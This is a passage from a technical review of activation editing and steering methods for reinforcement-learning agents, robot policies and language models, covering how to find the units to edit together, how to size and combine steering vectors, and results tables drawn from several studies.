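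An edit can also produce an abnormal combination of values even when each value is within its unit's normal range. In the corridor agent, units A and B can each be anything from 0 to 2, but B reaches 2 only when food is immediately to the agent's left, and A is then 2 as well. No observation could therefore produce the combination of A at 0 and B at 2, but an edit can. Checking each unit's range separately would miss this, and the number of such combinations grows with the number of units edited.

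In the drone experiments in *Latent Activation Editing*, the editor replaces the activations in risky moments with a prediction of what they would be some steps later, on the way to a crash, so that the policy reacts sooner. Predicting 10 steps ahead cut collisions to 583, but predicting 30 steps ahead led to 60,547, more than ten times as many as without any editing. The paper attributes this to distant predictions leaving the range of states that the policy normally passes through. But distant predictions are also less accurate, and activations that are normal for another moment can still be wrong for the current one.

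A simpler version of the editor replaces risky activations with values recorded before real crashes rather than invented ones, and it roughly halved collisions, to 2,678. This was much safer than predicting too far ahead but less safe than predicting 10 steps ahead, perhaps because the recordings rarely match the current situation closely.

Abnormal values don't always make an edit fail. The Cape Town team thinks that adding 4.8 to a whole layer also takes the network outside its normal states, yet the agent still reached the green key. A proper test would take two edits that work equally well in the original environment, one with normal values and one without, and apply both unchanged in new layouts. None of these studies did that, so a link between abnormal values and fragile edits is reasonable to suspect but hasn't been tested.

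## How can the units that need editing together be found?

An operator looking for one unit to edit can try them all, which takes 128 trials in a 128-channel layer like the one in the cheese-maze agent. The same layer contains 8,128 pairs and about 2.4 × 10^15 sets of eleven. At a thousand trials per second, testing every set of eleven would take about 77,000 years, and real trials would be slower because each requires running the agent in many environments. Every practical method therefore takes a shortcut that misses some sets.

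### A redundant pair

Suppose three units, P, Q and R, each output 1 when there is food on the agent's left and 0 otherwise. The score for stepping left is 4 × min(1, P + Q), where min picks the smaller of two numbers. The score for stepping right is always 2, and R affects neither score. The table shows what happens when a researcher sets some of the units to zero while there is food on the left.

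| Units set to zero | Score for left | Probability of left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.88 |
| Any one unit | 4 | 0.88 |
| P and R, or Q and R | 4 | 0.88 |
| P and Q | 0 | 0.12 |

Switching off either P or Q alone changes nothing, because the other still brings the sum to 1. Switching off both removes the behaviour. Someone who tested one unit at a time would conclude that none of the three matters. The corridor agent was an easier case, because switching off one of its two left-hand units made it slightly less likely to go left.

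Ranking the units by gradient also fails. A unit's gradient is the rate at which an output changes when the unit's activation changes very slightly. This method takes little compute, because one calculation gives the gradients of all the units. But P + Q is 2 here, so a tiny change to either unit leaves the smaller number at 1, and all three gradients are zero. Gradient ranking also missed Liu's arithmetic neuron.

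Correlation does better at finding P and Q, which are active exactly when the agent favours going left and so correlate perfectly with that behaviour. However, it also picks out R, which correlates perfectly with the behaviour but has no effect on it.

Testing all 8,128 pairs would find P and Q, and that many trials may be feasible. If three units backed each other up, the researcher would have to test 341,376 triples.

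A ranking also scores each unit separately, so the top two units may push the outputs in the same direction and give the operator only one useful control. Choosing a better pair requires comparing the units' effects on every output.

### Why correlation does not establish control

Unit R correlates with the agent's choice only because both depend on the food. Policy Dissection's frequency matching could pick a unit like R because of the same kind of shared dependence.

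*Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) describes each neuron with a decision tree, a short series of yes/no questions about the world that predicts the neuron's activation. For a driving policy, the questions concern quantities such as the car's speed and its distance from the lane centre. Each route through the tree gives a rule, such as "right of the lane centre and pointing left".

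The team then removed each of eight neurons from a driving policy trained to imitate recorded driving, and measured the share of the route that the car covered without crashing.

| Neuron removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of route covered | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

Neurons 3 and 4 mainly track the car's speed, yet removing either one barely mattered. Wang and colleagues suggest that the car doesn't need this information to stay in its lane. But since both neurons track speed, they could also be a redundant pair, like P and Q. Removing both would test this, but the pair the team removed was 3 and 7. The measure also counts only the distance driven without a crash, so neuron 3 may still affect how fast the car goes.

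Decision trees can suggest which units to group, because neurons that follow the same rule are candidates for a joint edit. Wang and colleagues roughly measure this sharing with the mutual information gap, which compares how much information the best-matching neuron carries about a rule with how much the second-best carries. The gap is near 1 if one neuron alone tracks each rule. It was 0.39 in the driving policy above and between 0.14 and 0.20 in five other network designs trained on the same task. These low values could mean that neurons in these networks often share rules, but the gap is also small when no neuron tracks a rule well.

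### Matching units to logical formulas

A logical formula can also describe a unit. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start from a list of simple true-or-false concepts, such as "the player's cards add up to 20" in blackjack. They record which of 10,000 game states activate each neuron. A search then joins concepts with "and", "or" and "not", keeps the ten best formulas at each stage, and stops when formulas contain five concepts.

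The match score is the number of states in which the neuron is active and the formula is true, divided by the number in which at least one of these holds. A perfect match scores 1. The table gives the scores for four neurons in a blackjack network that estimates the value of each action. The last column is the neuron's weight to "stick" (take no more cards) minus its weight to "hit" (take another), which is how far one extra unit of activation moves the choice towards sticking.

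| Neuron | Formula | Match score | Push towards sticking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Player has 17 to 21 | 0.92 | +0.214 |
| 17 | Dealer shows 7 to 10 | 0.89 | −0.112 |
| 6 | Player does not have 9, 10 or 11 | 0.89 | +0.267 |
| 13 | Player has 6 to 10 | 0.79 | −0.459 |

The neuron with the lowest match score has the strongest push, more than twice that of the neuron with the highest score. An operator therefore can't determine which neuron to edit from an accurate description.

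Jiang and colleagues say their experiments show that the neurons can be used to control behaviour, but the experiments change only the game state, not the neurons themselves. In one experiment, when they reduced the player's total from 20 to 14, neuron 28's activation fell from 2.04 to −1.03 and the network switched from sticking to hitting. But changing the total also changes the activations of many other neurons, any of which could have caused the switch.

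An easy, direct test of neuron 28 would be to set its activation to zero while keeping the total at 20. Based on the weights, this should reduce the advantage of sticking by 0.214 × 2.04, or 0.44. That is a large change in a game where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, but the paper doesn't report how large the advantage was, so it is unclear whether the change would reverse the decision.

The method is also limited to concepts that someone has listed. Babu and colleagues avoid writing this list for their robot model by choosing neurons according to the words associated with them.

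### Switching units off in groups

*How Do You Act?* (Meyes, Schneider and Meisen, 2020) is an early study of groups of units, in agents that swing a pole upright or keep it balanced. Each network had two hidden layers, of 400 and 300 units. The researchers set a block of neighbouring units to zero, covering between 5% and 90% of a layer, and moved the block along the layer ten units at a time.

The balancing agent did just as well after any block of 30% of its first-layer units was removed. When the task was to swing up a pole on a moving cart, removing most blocks of that size lowered the reward, but removing a few raised it. Blocks of 20 units gave more specific results. Removing units 100–119 or 270–289 made the agent fail to swing the pole up, while removing almost any other block left its reward close to normal.

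Testing overlapping blocks of neighboring units takes little compute and can find important regions, but it is poorly suited to finding redundant units. The order of units in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, so two units that can compensate for each other could be anywhere in it. With blocks of 20 moved ten units at a time along a layer of 400, two randomly placed units fall in the same block only about 7% of the time. Random groups, redrawn many times, would give every pair an equal chance of being tested together.

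Meyes and colleagues also found that when the swing-up agent balanced the pole, its first layer alternated between two distinct patterns of activity, one for each direction of the cart. Yet individual units correlated only weakly with the agent's actions. The direction was clear from the units together but not from most units alone, so ranking units by correlation would help little in finding those that make up the pattern.

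### Starting with everything and working backwards

Backward elimination avoids the redundancy problem by starting with an edit to every unit. The operator confirms that this edit works, then leaves units out one at a time. A unit stays out if the edit still works without it, and otherwise goes back in.

In the example, setting P, Q and R to zero stops the agent from favouring the left. The edit still works if R is left out, but the agent favours the left again if either P or Q is left out, so only P and Q need to be edited together. Finding this pair took four tests, and testing one unit at a time had not revealed it.

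The number of tests grows slowly with the number of units. One pass over 32 channels takes 32 tests after the first. The Cape Town team found a set of 13 channels this way, out of 347 million possible sets of that size. A more careful version tries every remaining unit in each round and drops the least useful one, which takes at most 8,256 tests for 128 channels.

However, the result can depend on the order in which the operator tries leaving units out. Suppose the operator wants to make the agent go left when there is no food, and starts by setting all three units to 1. Setting P or Q alone to 1 is enough to do this. If the operator tries leaving out P before Q, the procedure ends with Q; otherwise it ends with P. In both cases, the operator finds one unit that works but doesn't learn that the other would have worked too.

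Backward elimination can also keep units that the edit doesn't need. If two units have harmful side effects that cancel, leaving out either one spoils the edit, so both stay in, even though the edit would work without the pair. Elimination also can't start unless editing the full set works, which is a serious limit for edits more complicated than switching everything off. Starting from a shortlist helps with this. For example, correlation would shortlist P, Q and R, and elimination would then discard R.

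### Training a policy to form separate groups

The search is easier if training has already sorted the units into groups. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) give every neuron a position on a map and penalise connections more the stronger and longer they are. During training, they also swap neurons' positions whenever this lowers the penalty. Neurons that work together therefore end up close together, with few connections to the rest.

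The penalty also discourages redundancy. If length is ignored, a connection of strength w adds log(w + 1) to the penalty, so two connections of strength 1 add 1.39, while one of strength 2 adds 1.10. The standard penalty, which sums the strengths, is the same in both cases. Training is therefore less likely to leave pairs like P and Q.

An algorithm then divides the neurons into modules. It finds clusters with a standard method for networks, then merges neighbouring clusters as long as this improves a score. The score is higher when modules have few connections to neurons outside them and the activations of the neurons within each module rise and fall together.

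The team tested this on small grid games, using policies with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The modules mostly corresponded to directions of movement. Disabling one module, by replacing all its weights and biases with −50, cut forward and backward moves by 83% in a three-dimensional game. In a game about reaching the right key, disabling another module cut up and down moves by 95%. With a weaker penalty, the modules were less separate, and disabling the left-right module cut left and right moves by only 42%.

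Disabling a module also left the rest of the policy fairly competent. In the obstacle games the agent reached its goal less often, but the share of its moves that ended in failure did not rise. Reversing the sign of a module's parameters did much more damage. In the key game, up and down moves normally led to 37 successes for every failure. Disabling the module reduced this to 9 successes for every failure, and reversing it led to 103 failures for every success.

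By the time separate modules appeared, the agents' average return had fallen by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle games, but by only 0.8% in the key game. Training took 17% longer. The operator also has to plan to use the penalty before training, because the method can't sort the units of a policy already trained without it.

The groups may also not be the ones an operator wants. A policy for the video game Pong formed only one module, so there was nothing to edit separately. Soligo and colleagues changed parameters, not activations, so their tests show that the modules control movement but not which activations an operator should set to steer the agent. The researchers suggest that activation edits may work better in larger networks, where modules will probably be less independent.

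### Measuring how parts respond to changes in training

A newer approach asks which parts of a network would be affected if its training changed slightly. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, apply it to a mouse that looks for cheese in an open 11-by-11 grid. The method makes small random changes to the weights of one part of the network, favouring changes that cost little reward. For each altered copy it computes two numbers:

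- the extra reward that the copy loses overall
- how much more reward it loses from one chosen starting position than from the average position

The part's susceptibility to that starting position is minus the covariance of these two numbers. A positive value means making the position more common in training would make that part of the network more complex, in a technical sense. Repeating this for every position gives each part a profile of the starting positions it is sensitive to.

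In 80 of 101 agents, the profiles singled out one or two of the four straight directions from the cheese to the mouse, although all directions were equally common in training. The team then tested whether this affected steering. They recorded a layer's activations, moved the cheese to the opposite side of the mouse, recorded the activations again, and added increasing multiples of the change to the first recording. A multiple of 1 reproduces the second recording exactly. In the last hidden layer, turning the mouse away from the cheese took a multiple about 0.08 higher on average in the singled-out directions than in the others. The singled-out directions needed a larger multiple, as expected, in 76% of the agents.

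That is good evidence that susceptibilities detect something real, but the effect is modest, and in the first block of layers it was slightly reversed. The method also missed part of what was there. By the end of training it singled out directions in only 2 of 97 agents, even though the directions it had singled out earlier in training were still harder to steer away from.

The main limitation for choosing units is scale. Elliott and colleagues measured six large parts of the network, such as a whole layer, so an operator could at most use the results to decide which layer to search. Under the definition, a part could be as small as one unit, but each part needs its own set of altered copies, and testing a copy of an agent usually means running it.

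The method has separated smaller parts in language models, which take less compute to test. In *Structural Inference*, Baker and colleagues (2026) tabulated how a small model's components responded to different pieces of text. Patterns in the table separated groups of components with different functions, including induction heads, which continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text. The same analysis of an agent's units might reveal groups worth editing together, but P, Q and R show why an operator would still have to test each group by editing it.

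### Are sparse-autoencoder features better handles than units?

The features of a sparse autoencoder are ready-made groups of units, which could solve the problem of the redundant pair. P, Q and R always have the same value, so an autoencoder would probably represent them with a single feature. Switching off that feature would set all three to zero and remove the behaviour in one test.

But the autoencoder groups units because they are active together, so it can't separate the useful P and Q from R. An operator would also need other features to set P and Q separately. The search for combinations can also be larger. An autoencoder with four times as many features as a 128-channel layer has 130,816 pairs of features to test, about 16 times the number of channel pairs.

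There is some evidence that groups of units summarise a policy compactly. When Wang and colleagues analysed 128 activations in a larger policy for a running robot, ten fixed combinations accounted for 82% of the variation. These combinations came from a simpler method than a sparse autoencoder, and a combination that varies a lot doesn't necessarily control anything. The drone experiments by Das and colleagues give more direct evidence for features, because the edits changed the drones' behaviour with few collisions.

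However, the Cape Town team's autoencoders found no separate feature for any key, and in the Sokoban agent single channels matched planned actions slightly better than features did. So features are worth trying when many units seem to carry the same signal, but less so when a channel already has a clear meaning. The Sokoban comparison measures how well features and channels describe the agent's plans, though, and the blackjack neurons show that the most descriptive unit doesn't necessarily give the strongest control.

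## How should several edits be sized so that they work together?

Once an operator has chosen a group of units, each unit needs a value. Testing every combination of ten values across the eleven cheese-tracking channels would take 100 billion trials, so most methods allow far fewer combinations. The simplest method sets every unit to the same value. Others copy the ratios between the units' values from recorded activations or calculate them from a goal, and some search for a separate value for each unit.

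### One strength for every unit

If all the edits share one strength, the operator has only one number to tune. Mini and colleagues settled on +5.5 when they edited one cheese channel but +1.0 when they edited all eleven, so anyone who changes the set of edited channels has to tune the strength again.

A shared strength also works only if the units' effects don't cancel. In the corridor agent, units A and B count towards stepping left, and unit C counts double towards stepping right. Adding the same number to all three raises both scores equally, so the agent's behaviour doesn't change, however large the number is. To send the agent left, the operator has to change C by a different amount from A and B.

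### Copying the proportions from recorded activations

Contrastive activation addition takes the proportions from two sets of examples, one that shows the wanted behaviour and one that doesn't. The steering vector v is the difference between their average activations:

v = average(wanted examples) − average(unwanted examples)

The edit adds α × v to the layer's activations, where α is the strength. For the corridor agent, one example with food on the left and one with food on the right give v = (2, 2, 0) − (0, 0, 2) = (2, 2, −2). If the food is on the right and α is 1, the edit produces exactly the activations for food on the left. The cheese vector comes from the same kind of subtraction.

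Two examples usually differ in irrelevant ways too, and those differences end up in the vector. For a language model, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) reduces this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs of examples.

The method has helped only a little in robots. Miao and colleagues made vectors from successful and failed runs and tested them on seven pairings of a robot policy with a set of tasks. The vectors raised the mean success rate by 0 to 10 percentage points. Their own edit, COAST, which rescales many directions by different amounts, raised it by 11 to 33 points. They argue that success differs from failure along several directions, about 1% of the 1,024 in one policy's layer, and that a single vector captures only part of the difference.

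### Why comparing outcomes fails at a fork

Poupart and colleagues built a small gridworld to show a more basic problem. The agent was trained only to reach its goal, which it can do by an upper or a lower route. Unedited, it takes the upper route 43% of the time. Suppose the operator wants it to prefer that route.

Recording successful runs along both routes and subtracting one set of activations from the other gives zero at the starting square. Both runs start there with the same observation, and the policy has no memory, so its activations are the same. They start to differ only after the agent has chosen a route.

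Averaging over whole runs gives a nonzero vector, but it reflects the agent being on the upper route rather than choosing it. On the first square of that route, the agent moves right with probability 0.91, so making the starting square look more like that square won't necessarily make the agent go up.

The cheese vector avoids this problem because it compares two observations, one with cheese and one without, rather than two outcomes. The operator can't do the same here because nothing the agent observes marks one route as preferred. Robot policies may fall in between, because a run that is going to fail may look different before the failure, for instance if the gripper is badly placed, and the comparison can pick up that difference.

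### Calculating the proportions from a goal

Policy Gradient Steering, the method that Poupart and colleagues propose, gives credit to actions. The operator runs the agent and scores what happens, for example +1 for a success by the upper route and −1 for a success by the lower one. For every step, the method then computes how a small change in each activation would have altered the probability of the action that the agent took. The steering vector is an average over all the steps:

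v = average of (G − b) × ∇ log π(a | o)

Here π(a | o) is the probability the policy gave action a on observation o, and ∇ log π is the gradient of its logarithm, with one number for each edited unit. G is the total score from that step onwards, though later scores can count for less. Subtracting b, a typical value of G, reduces noise. If the runs came from another policy, the method also weights each step by the probability the edited policy gives the action, divided by the probability the other policy gave it.

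The corridor agent shows why this works at a fork. With no food in sight, all three activations are 0 and the agent is equally likely to go left or right. Slightly raising A or B increases the log-probability of going left at a rate of 0.5, and raising C decreases it at a rate of 1. A run to the left with a score of +1 therefore contributes (0.5, 0.5, −1). A run to the right has the gradient (−0.5, −0.5, 1), so with a score of −1 it contributes the same vector. Subtracting one run's activations from the other's would instead give zero.

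### Setting the strength from a budget

A strength of 1 may be tiny for one vector and destructive for another, because vectors differ in length and in how much the later layers react to them. Poupart and colleagues therefore start from a limit on how far the edit may shift the policy. They measure the shift by the action KL, which compares the action probabilities before and after the edit, averaged over observations. For small edits it grows with the square of the strength:

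action KL ≈ ½ × α² × s

The sensitivity s is the average squared rate at which the log-probabilities of the agent's actions change along v. Setting the action KL equal to a budget ε gives the strength:

α = √(2ε / s)

In the corridor example, moving along v changes the log-probability of going left at a rate of 1.5 and of going right at a rate of −1.5, so s is 2.25. A budget of 0.1 gives a strength of 0.30, which raises the probability of going left from 0.50 to 0.71. The true action KL is 0.097, close to the budget. A budget of 1 gives a strength of 0.94 but a true action KL of 0.78, because the approximation gets worse as edits get larger.

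In the gridworld, a budget of 0.1 produced a measured action KL of 0.097. The formula is unreliable when s is close to zero because it gives an enormous strength. Poupart and colleagues had this problem with one of the retraining methods they used for comparison.

*Neural Procedural Memory* (2026), which steers language-model agents, instead measures the action KL directly. It tries a list of candidate strengths and keeps the largest whose KL stays under a threshold. This takes more computation but doesn't depend on the approximation.

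A budget makes edits comparable, but it doesn't show which strength works best for a task. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the activation changes that reinforcement learning produced in a robot model and adds them to the original model at several strengths. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task set | Unedited | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
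| LIBERO Goal | 82.8 | 88.2 | 84.4 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| LIBERO Object | 95.4 | 95.2 | 97.6 | 98.0 | 98.8 |
| LIBERO Spatial | 85.0 | 86.4 | 92.0 | 90.0 | 90.2 |

The strength that worked best for the Object tasks made the robot clearly worse than no edit on the Goal tasks.

### Results at the fork

The next table shows how often the gridworld agent took the requested route. The researchers built each method's edit from runs of the unedited agent and chose its strength on separate runs.

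| Method | Upper route, when requested | Lower route, when requested |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Random vector | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| COAST | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Policy Gradient Steering | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning (retraining all the weights) | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Contrastive addition did no better than a random vector, as expected from the argument about the fork. COAST, which also builds its edit from the activations in the two sets of runs, did little better. The new method came close to fine-tuning, and on the upper route the gap between them was smaller than the variation between repeated fits. Its vector also worked in both directions, unlike the cheese vector.

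Policy Gradient Steering edited both hidden layers while the contrastive methods edited only the second, but this advantage doesn't explain the result. When Poupart and colleagues restricted it to the second layer, the agent still took the upper route 81% of the time. One demonstration of each route was also enough to reach 82%.

The edit has a side effect because it adds the same vector on every square. In the version fitted to one demonstration per route, the probability of going up from the start rose from 0.42 to 0.73, as intended. But at the upper right corner, where the agent needs to go down to reach the goal, the probability of going down fell from 0.93 to 0.75. The average path grew from 4.36 steps to 4.51.

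### More passing in football

Poupart and colleagues also tested the method on teams in a football simulator. One team rarely passed, so the researchers rewarded completed passes and gave each kind of edit an action KL budget of 0.1. Completed passes rose from 6.0 to 29.8 per match and attempts rose from 12.8 to 64.0, so the share of passes completed stayed at about 47%.

A random vector with a similar action KL left completed passes at 5.6, which is good evidence that the direction of the edit matters. Fine-tuning left them at 4.8, although LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, reached 32.0. Completed passes varied a lot between matches, with a standard deviation of 16 for the edited team. The team's average goal difference went from +0.2 to −0.4, but the variation is too large to tell whether the extra passing hurt.

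The gains transferred consistently to other opponents. The researchers fitted three versions, each against a different opponent, and all three increased average completed passes against each of four teams.

Other football results were much weaker. The researchers also fitted passing edits for each of the four teams using data from both sides of matches the team played against itself. With these edits, the team that was originally reluctant to pass rose only to 12.0 completed passes, and another team fell from 70.2 to 28.2. Edits meant to win the ball back more often changed little, and edits meant to produce more shots lowered the average for three of the four teams. The rise to 29.8, which the method achieved with suitable data, is therefore not a typical result.

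Poupart and colleagues identify choosing the fitting data as a central difficulty. Winning the ball back poses a further difficulty because it is a team event, so the method has to determine which player's actions to credit.

### Searching for a separate strength for each unit

All the vectors so far fix the proportions between units, so the operator can adjust only α. Searching for a separate strength for each unit gives the person designing the edit more freedom.

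*Sparse Activation Editing for Reliable Instruction Following in Narratives* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) did this for language models, editing the features of a sparse autoencoder rather than single neurons. In the paper's main test, the model had to keep a story realistic even when the user asked for something magical, such as a detective who sees the crime in a vision.

To choose the features, they had the model rewrite stories to follow or break the rule, then counted how often each feature was active in the two versions. They kept the 15 features that most consistently supported the rule and the 15 that most consistently opposed it, which left 30 strengths to set.

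The edit sizes were set by Bayesian optimisation, a search method for cases where each trial takes a lot of computation. The search starts with ten random settings and scores the model's responses to a fixed batch of examples under each one. It then fits a statistical model that predicts the score of untried settings, tests the setting with the largest expected improvement, and repeats. The score rises when the model follows the rule and writes well, and falls when it refuses to answer.

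The table shows how often each model followed the rule. The fixed offset changes the same features by adding an amount based on average activations. CMA-ES is another search method.

| Language model | No edit | Fixed offset | CMA-ES | Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.340 | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.860 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.307 | 0.847 | 0.867 | 0.887 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.227 | 0.210 | 0.413 | 0.533 |

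In the two larger models, most of the improvement came from editing the right features by a fixed offset, and the search added 4 to 9 percentage points. In the smallest model, the fixed offset achieved nothing, and all of the improvement came from the search. But Zhao and colleagues didn't search for the best single multiple of the fixed offset, so some of the search's gain may come from a better overall strength, which scaling every edit by the same number could also have provided.

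The comparison of feature groups is stronger evidence for giving edits separate strengths. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing only the supporting features scored 0.767, editing only the opposing ones scored 0.789, and editing both scored 0.860. The two groups' directions were nearly at right angles, so turning one group down isn't the same as turning the other up. Performance improved as the number of features per group rose from 5 to 15, then levelled off or fell slightly at 20.

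Trials usually take longer with an agent than with a language model, so the number of strengths to search matters more. The strengths also stay fixed after the search. Babu and colleagues instead use a learned controller that sets a separate value for each chosen neuron at every step.

### Following a curve instead of a straight line

Even well-chosen proportions may be right only for one size of edit. Suppose two units represent a robot's heading, with north as (0, 1), east as (1, 0) and south as (0, −1). The natural activations lie on a circle. A straight line from north to south passes through (0, 0), which doesn't represent any heading. To turn smoothly through east, the first unit has to rise from 0 to 1 and fall back to 0 while the second falls steadily from 1 to −1. Scaling a fixed vector can't produce this path, because the proportions have to change during the turn.

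Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found curves like this in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations for each correct answer. The averages for the seven days formed a loop in the order of the week, and the team fitted a smooth curve through them. Such a curve, or a surface with more dimensions, is called a manifold.

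They then moved the activations from one day's average to another's, either along the curve or in a straight line. The model's answer went through the days in order along the curve, but on the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of some straight paths, in this and similar tasks, unrelated words became more likely than any single correct type of answer.

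To measure this, the team added up how far the model's output probabilities strayed from those it produces naturally. For days, the total was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. For months, it was 0.36 along the curve and 1.09 along the straight line. On average over four tasks, the total was 2.8 times as large along the straight line as along the curve.

Both paths end at the same activations, so the curve makes no difference when an operator only wants to switch from one extreme to the other. The curve helps with intermediate settings, such as a moderate speed or a place halfway across a room. Position on the curve is still one independent control, but it moves the units in proportions that change with the setting.

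A surface can provide two controls, one for each coordinate. In another test, the team gave the model sequences of words that followed a random walk on a hidden 5-by-5 grid, and the activations came to form a curved surface that matched the grid. Moving along one coordinate of the surface changed the row and barely affected the column, and moving along the other did the reverse.

Nobody seems to have tried this on an agent's policy. The closest test used a network trained to predict the next video frame in Mountain Car, a simple game in which a car has to get out of a valley. Edits along the curve moved the car smoothly through the predicted frames, whereas edits along the straight line produced blurred or ambiguous cars. The frames are reasonable evidence, but the accompanying probabilities over the car's position are weaker because they were calculated from how close the edited activations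 were to points on the curve, which favours edits that stay on it.

The method also requires recordings across the whole range of settings and some knowledge of how those settings are ordered. Using natural activations doesn't guarantee control either, since copying the activations of whole cheese channels from another run often failed to redirect the mouse in the maze.

### Adding edits made for different goals

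An operator may want several changes at once, and adding vectors made separately would avoid fitting a new edit for every combination. Mini and colleagues found that the cheese and top-right vectors could work together, but their only evidence was pictures of one maze. Poupart and colleagues measured how well vectors work together in chess.

The experiment used a policy that imitates chess players rated around 1500, with a separate edit for each of three tactics. In a fork, one piece attacks two others at once. In a pin, a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. In a skewer, the more valuable piece is in front and has to move, exposing the one behind. Each edit adds one number to each of 64 channels in six blocks of layers, so it contains 384 fitted numbers and changes 24,576 activations, but it has only one strength setting.

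Each edit had a budget of 0.1. On its own, an edit increased the log-probability of the correct move in its own kind of puzzle by 0.403 on average, which multiplies a typical probability by about 1.5. With all three edits switched on, the average gain was 0.804, a factor of about 2.2. Every tactic gained at least about one and a half times as much from the combinations as from its own edit.

The three edits clearly reinforced one another, but combining them also changed the policy much more, with an action KL of 0.69. The small-edit formula predicts about 0.3 if the edits have unrelated effects and 0.9 if they all have the same effect. The formula is rough for changes this large, but the result suggests that the edits overlap a good deal. Perhaps each partly makes the policy favour tactical moves in general.

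A fairer comparison would scale the combination down until its action KL was back to 0.1. By the same formula, that requires cutting all three strengths to 38% of their original values, which would probably give a gain of about 0.3 or somewhat more. This is less than the 0.403 a tactic gains from its own edit, but it would apply to all three tactics at once. Poupart and colleagues didn't rescale the combination. They also don't report how the fork edit affects pins, so it is unclear whether an operator could strengthen one tactic without changing the others.

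Adding edits also works with other methods. Fine-tuning gave a combined gain of 0.807, but its three changes required storing 663,552 numbers instead of 1,152. For language models, *First-Order Steering* (2026) reports that vectors derived from changes in a model's weights combine accurately by addition.

Fitting more numbers did not improve the chess edits. A version with a separate number for every channel and square had 64 times as many numbers, but its combined gain was only 0.443. Forty puzzles per tactic may be too few to fit such a detailed pattern.

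### When combined edits interfere

In the same chess experiments, adding edits failed in one case. The table shows the effect of placing edits in different parts of the network, each with a budget of 0.1.

| Location of the edits | Gain from one edit | Gain from all three | Action KL of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 0.417 | 0.765 | 0.72 |
| All six blocks | 0.403 | 0.805 | 0.69 |
| Last block | 0.152 | 0.104 | 0.64 |
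| Output layers only | 0.093 | −0.082 | 0.64 |

In the output layers, each edit helped a little by itself, but together they made the correct moves less likely than with no edit, a failure that testing each edit alone would have missed. There are probably too few layers after these edits to adapt their effect to the position on the board.

Placing the three edits in different blocks helped slightly. One such arrangement gave a combined gain of 0.774 with an action KL of 0.62, compared with 0.764 and 0.72 when all three were in the same block.

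Vectors can also interfere because they point in partly opposite or partly similar directions. In *ORBIT* (2026), the cosine of the angle between vectors for writing tones in a language model was −0.45 for "concise" and "expert", and 0.46 for "casual" and "empathetic". If two vectors have length 1, adding both moves the activations along the first by 1 plus the cosine. Adding "expert" would therefore cut the movement towards "concise" from 1 to 0.55, while adding "empathetic" would raise the movement towards "casual" from 1 to 1.46. Longer vectors can also outweigh shorter ones.

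One remedy is to remove the overlap before adding. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a version that subtracts from the second vector the part that lies along the first:

v₂′ = v₂ − (v₂ · u₁) × u₁

Here u₁ is the first vector scaled to length 1, and the dot product v₂ · u₁ measures the overlap. The second vector then no longer moves the activations along the first, but it may lose part of its own effect. The same paper also considers averaging the vectors, with or without first scaling them to the same length.

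Removing the overlap between edit vectors doesn't always remove the overlap between their effects. In the corridor agent, an edit to A and an edit to B are at right angles, so the formula would leave both unchanged, yet both push the agent left. You would see this by comparing how the edits change the action probabilities. With no food in sight, adding 1 to either unit gives an action KL of 0.12, and adding 1 to both gives 0.43, well above the 0.24 expected if their effects were unrelated.

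## Should the edits change while the agent is acting?

Babu and colleagues argue that an edit's strength should change during a task. In their example, a robot arm has to put a mug in a microwave and close the door, and no single strength suits both the lift and the insertion. Without an edit, the arm carries the mug too low and fails to place it properly. An edit that raises the arm helps at first, but if it stays at full strength, the arm hits the top of the microwave.

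An edit can change over time without feedback. For example, an operator could schedule a strong edit for the first few seconds and none afterwards, which would work if the mug and the microwave were always in the same places. When their positions change, the edit has to respond to what is happening. In Policy Dissection, a person watching the robot adjusted the edit. Later methods use a formula or a second network.

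Adapting during a task can also help when the operator doesn't edit activations. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) steers a robot model by rewording its instructions, and rewording them throughout the task worked better than rewording them once at the start.

### Holding "slow" neurons at a constant

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) developed the fixed edits that Babu and colleagues set out to improve. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Researchers build them by retraining models that already handle images and text. As in the language models that Liu studied, each neuron adds a fixed pattern, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream.

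Passing a neuron's pattern through the model's output layer shows which words the neuron makes more likely. One neuron's list begins with "slow" and "slowly". Häon and colleagues grouped neurons with similar words and set every neuron in a group to the same constant, so the edit has one independent control. Finding neurons by their words takes no robot data.

One experiment held 10 or 20 neurons in OpenVLA, a robot model with 7 billion parameters, at values between 2 and 20 during ten long simulated tasks. The arm moved 27.7% farther on average with the "fast" neurons edited than with the "slow" ones. But this compares the two edits only with each other, so the "slow" edit could account for the whole difference.

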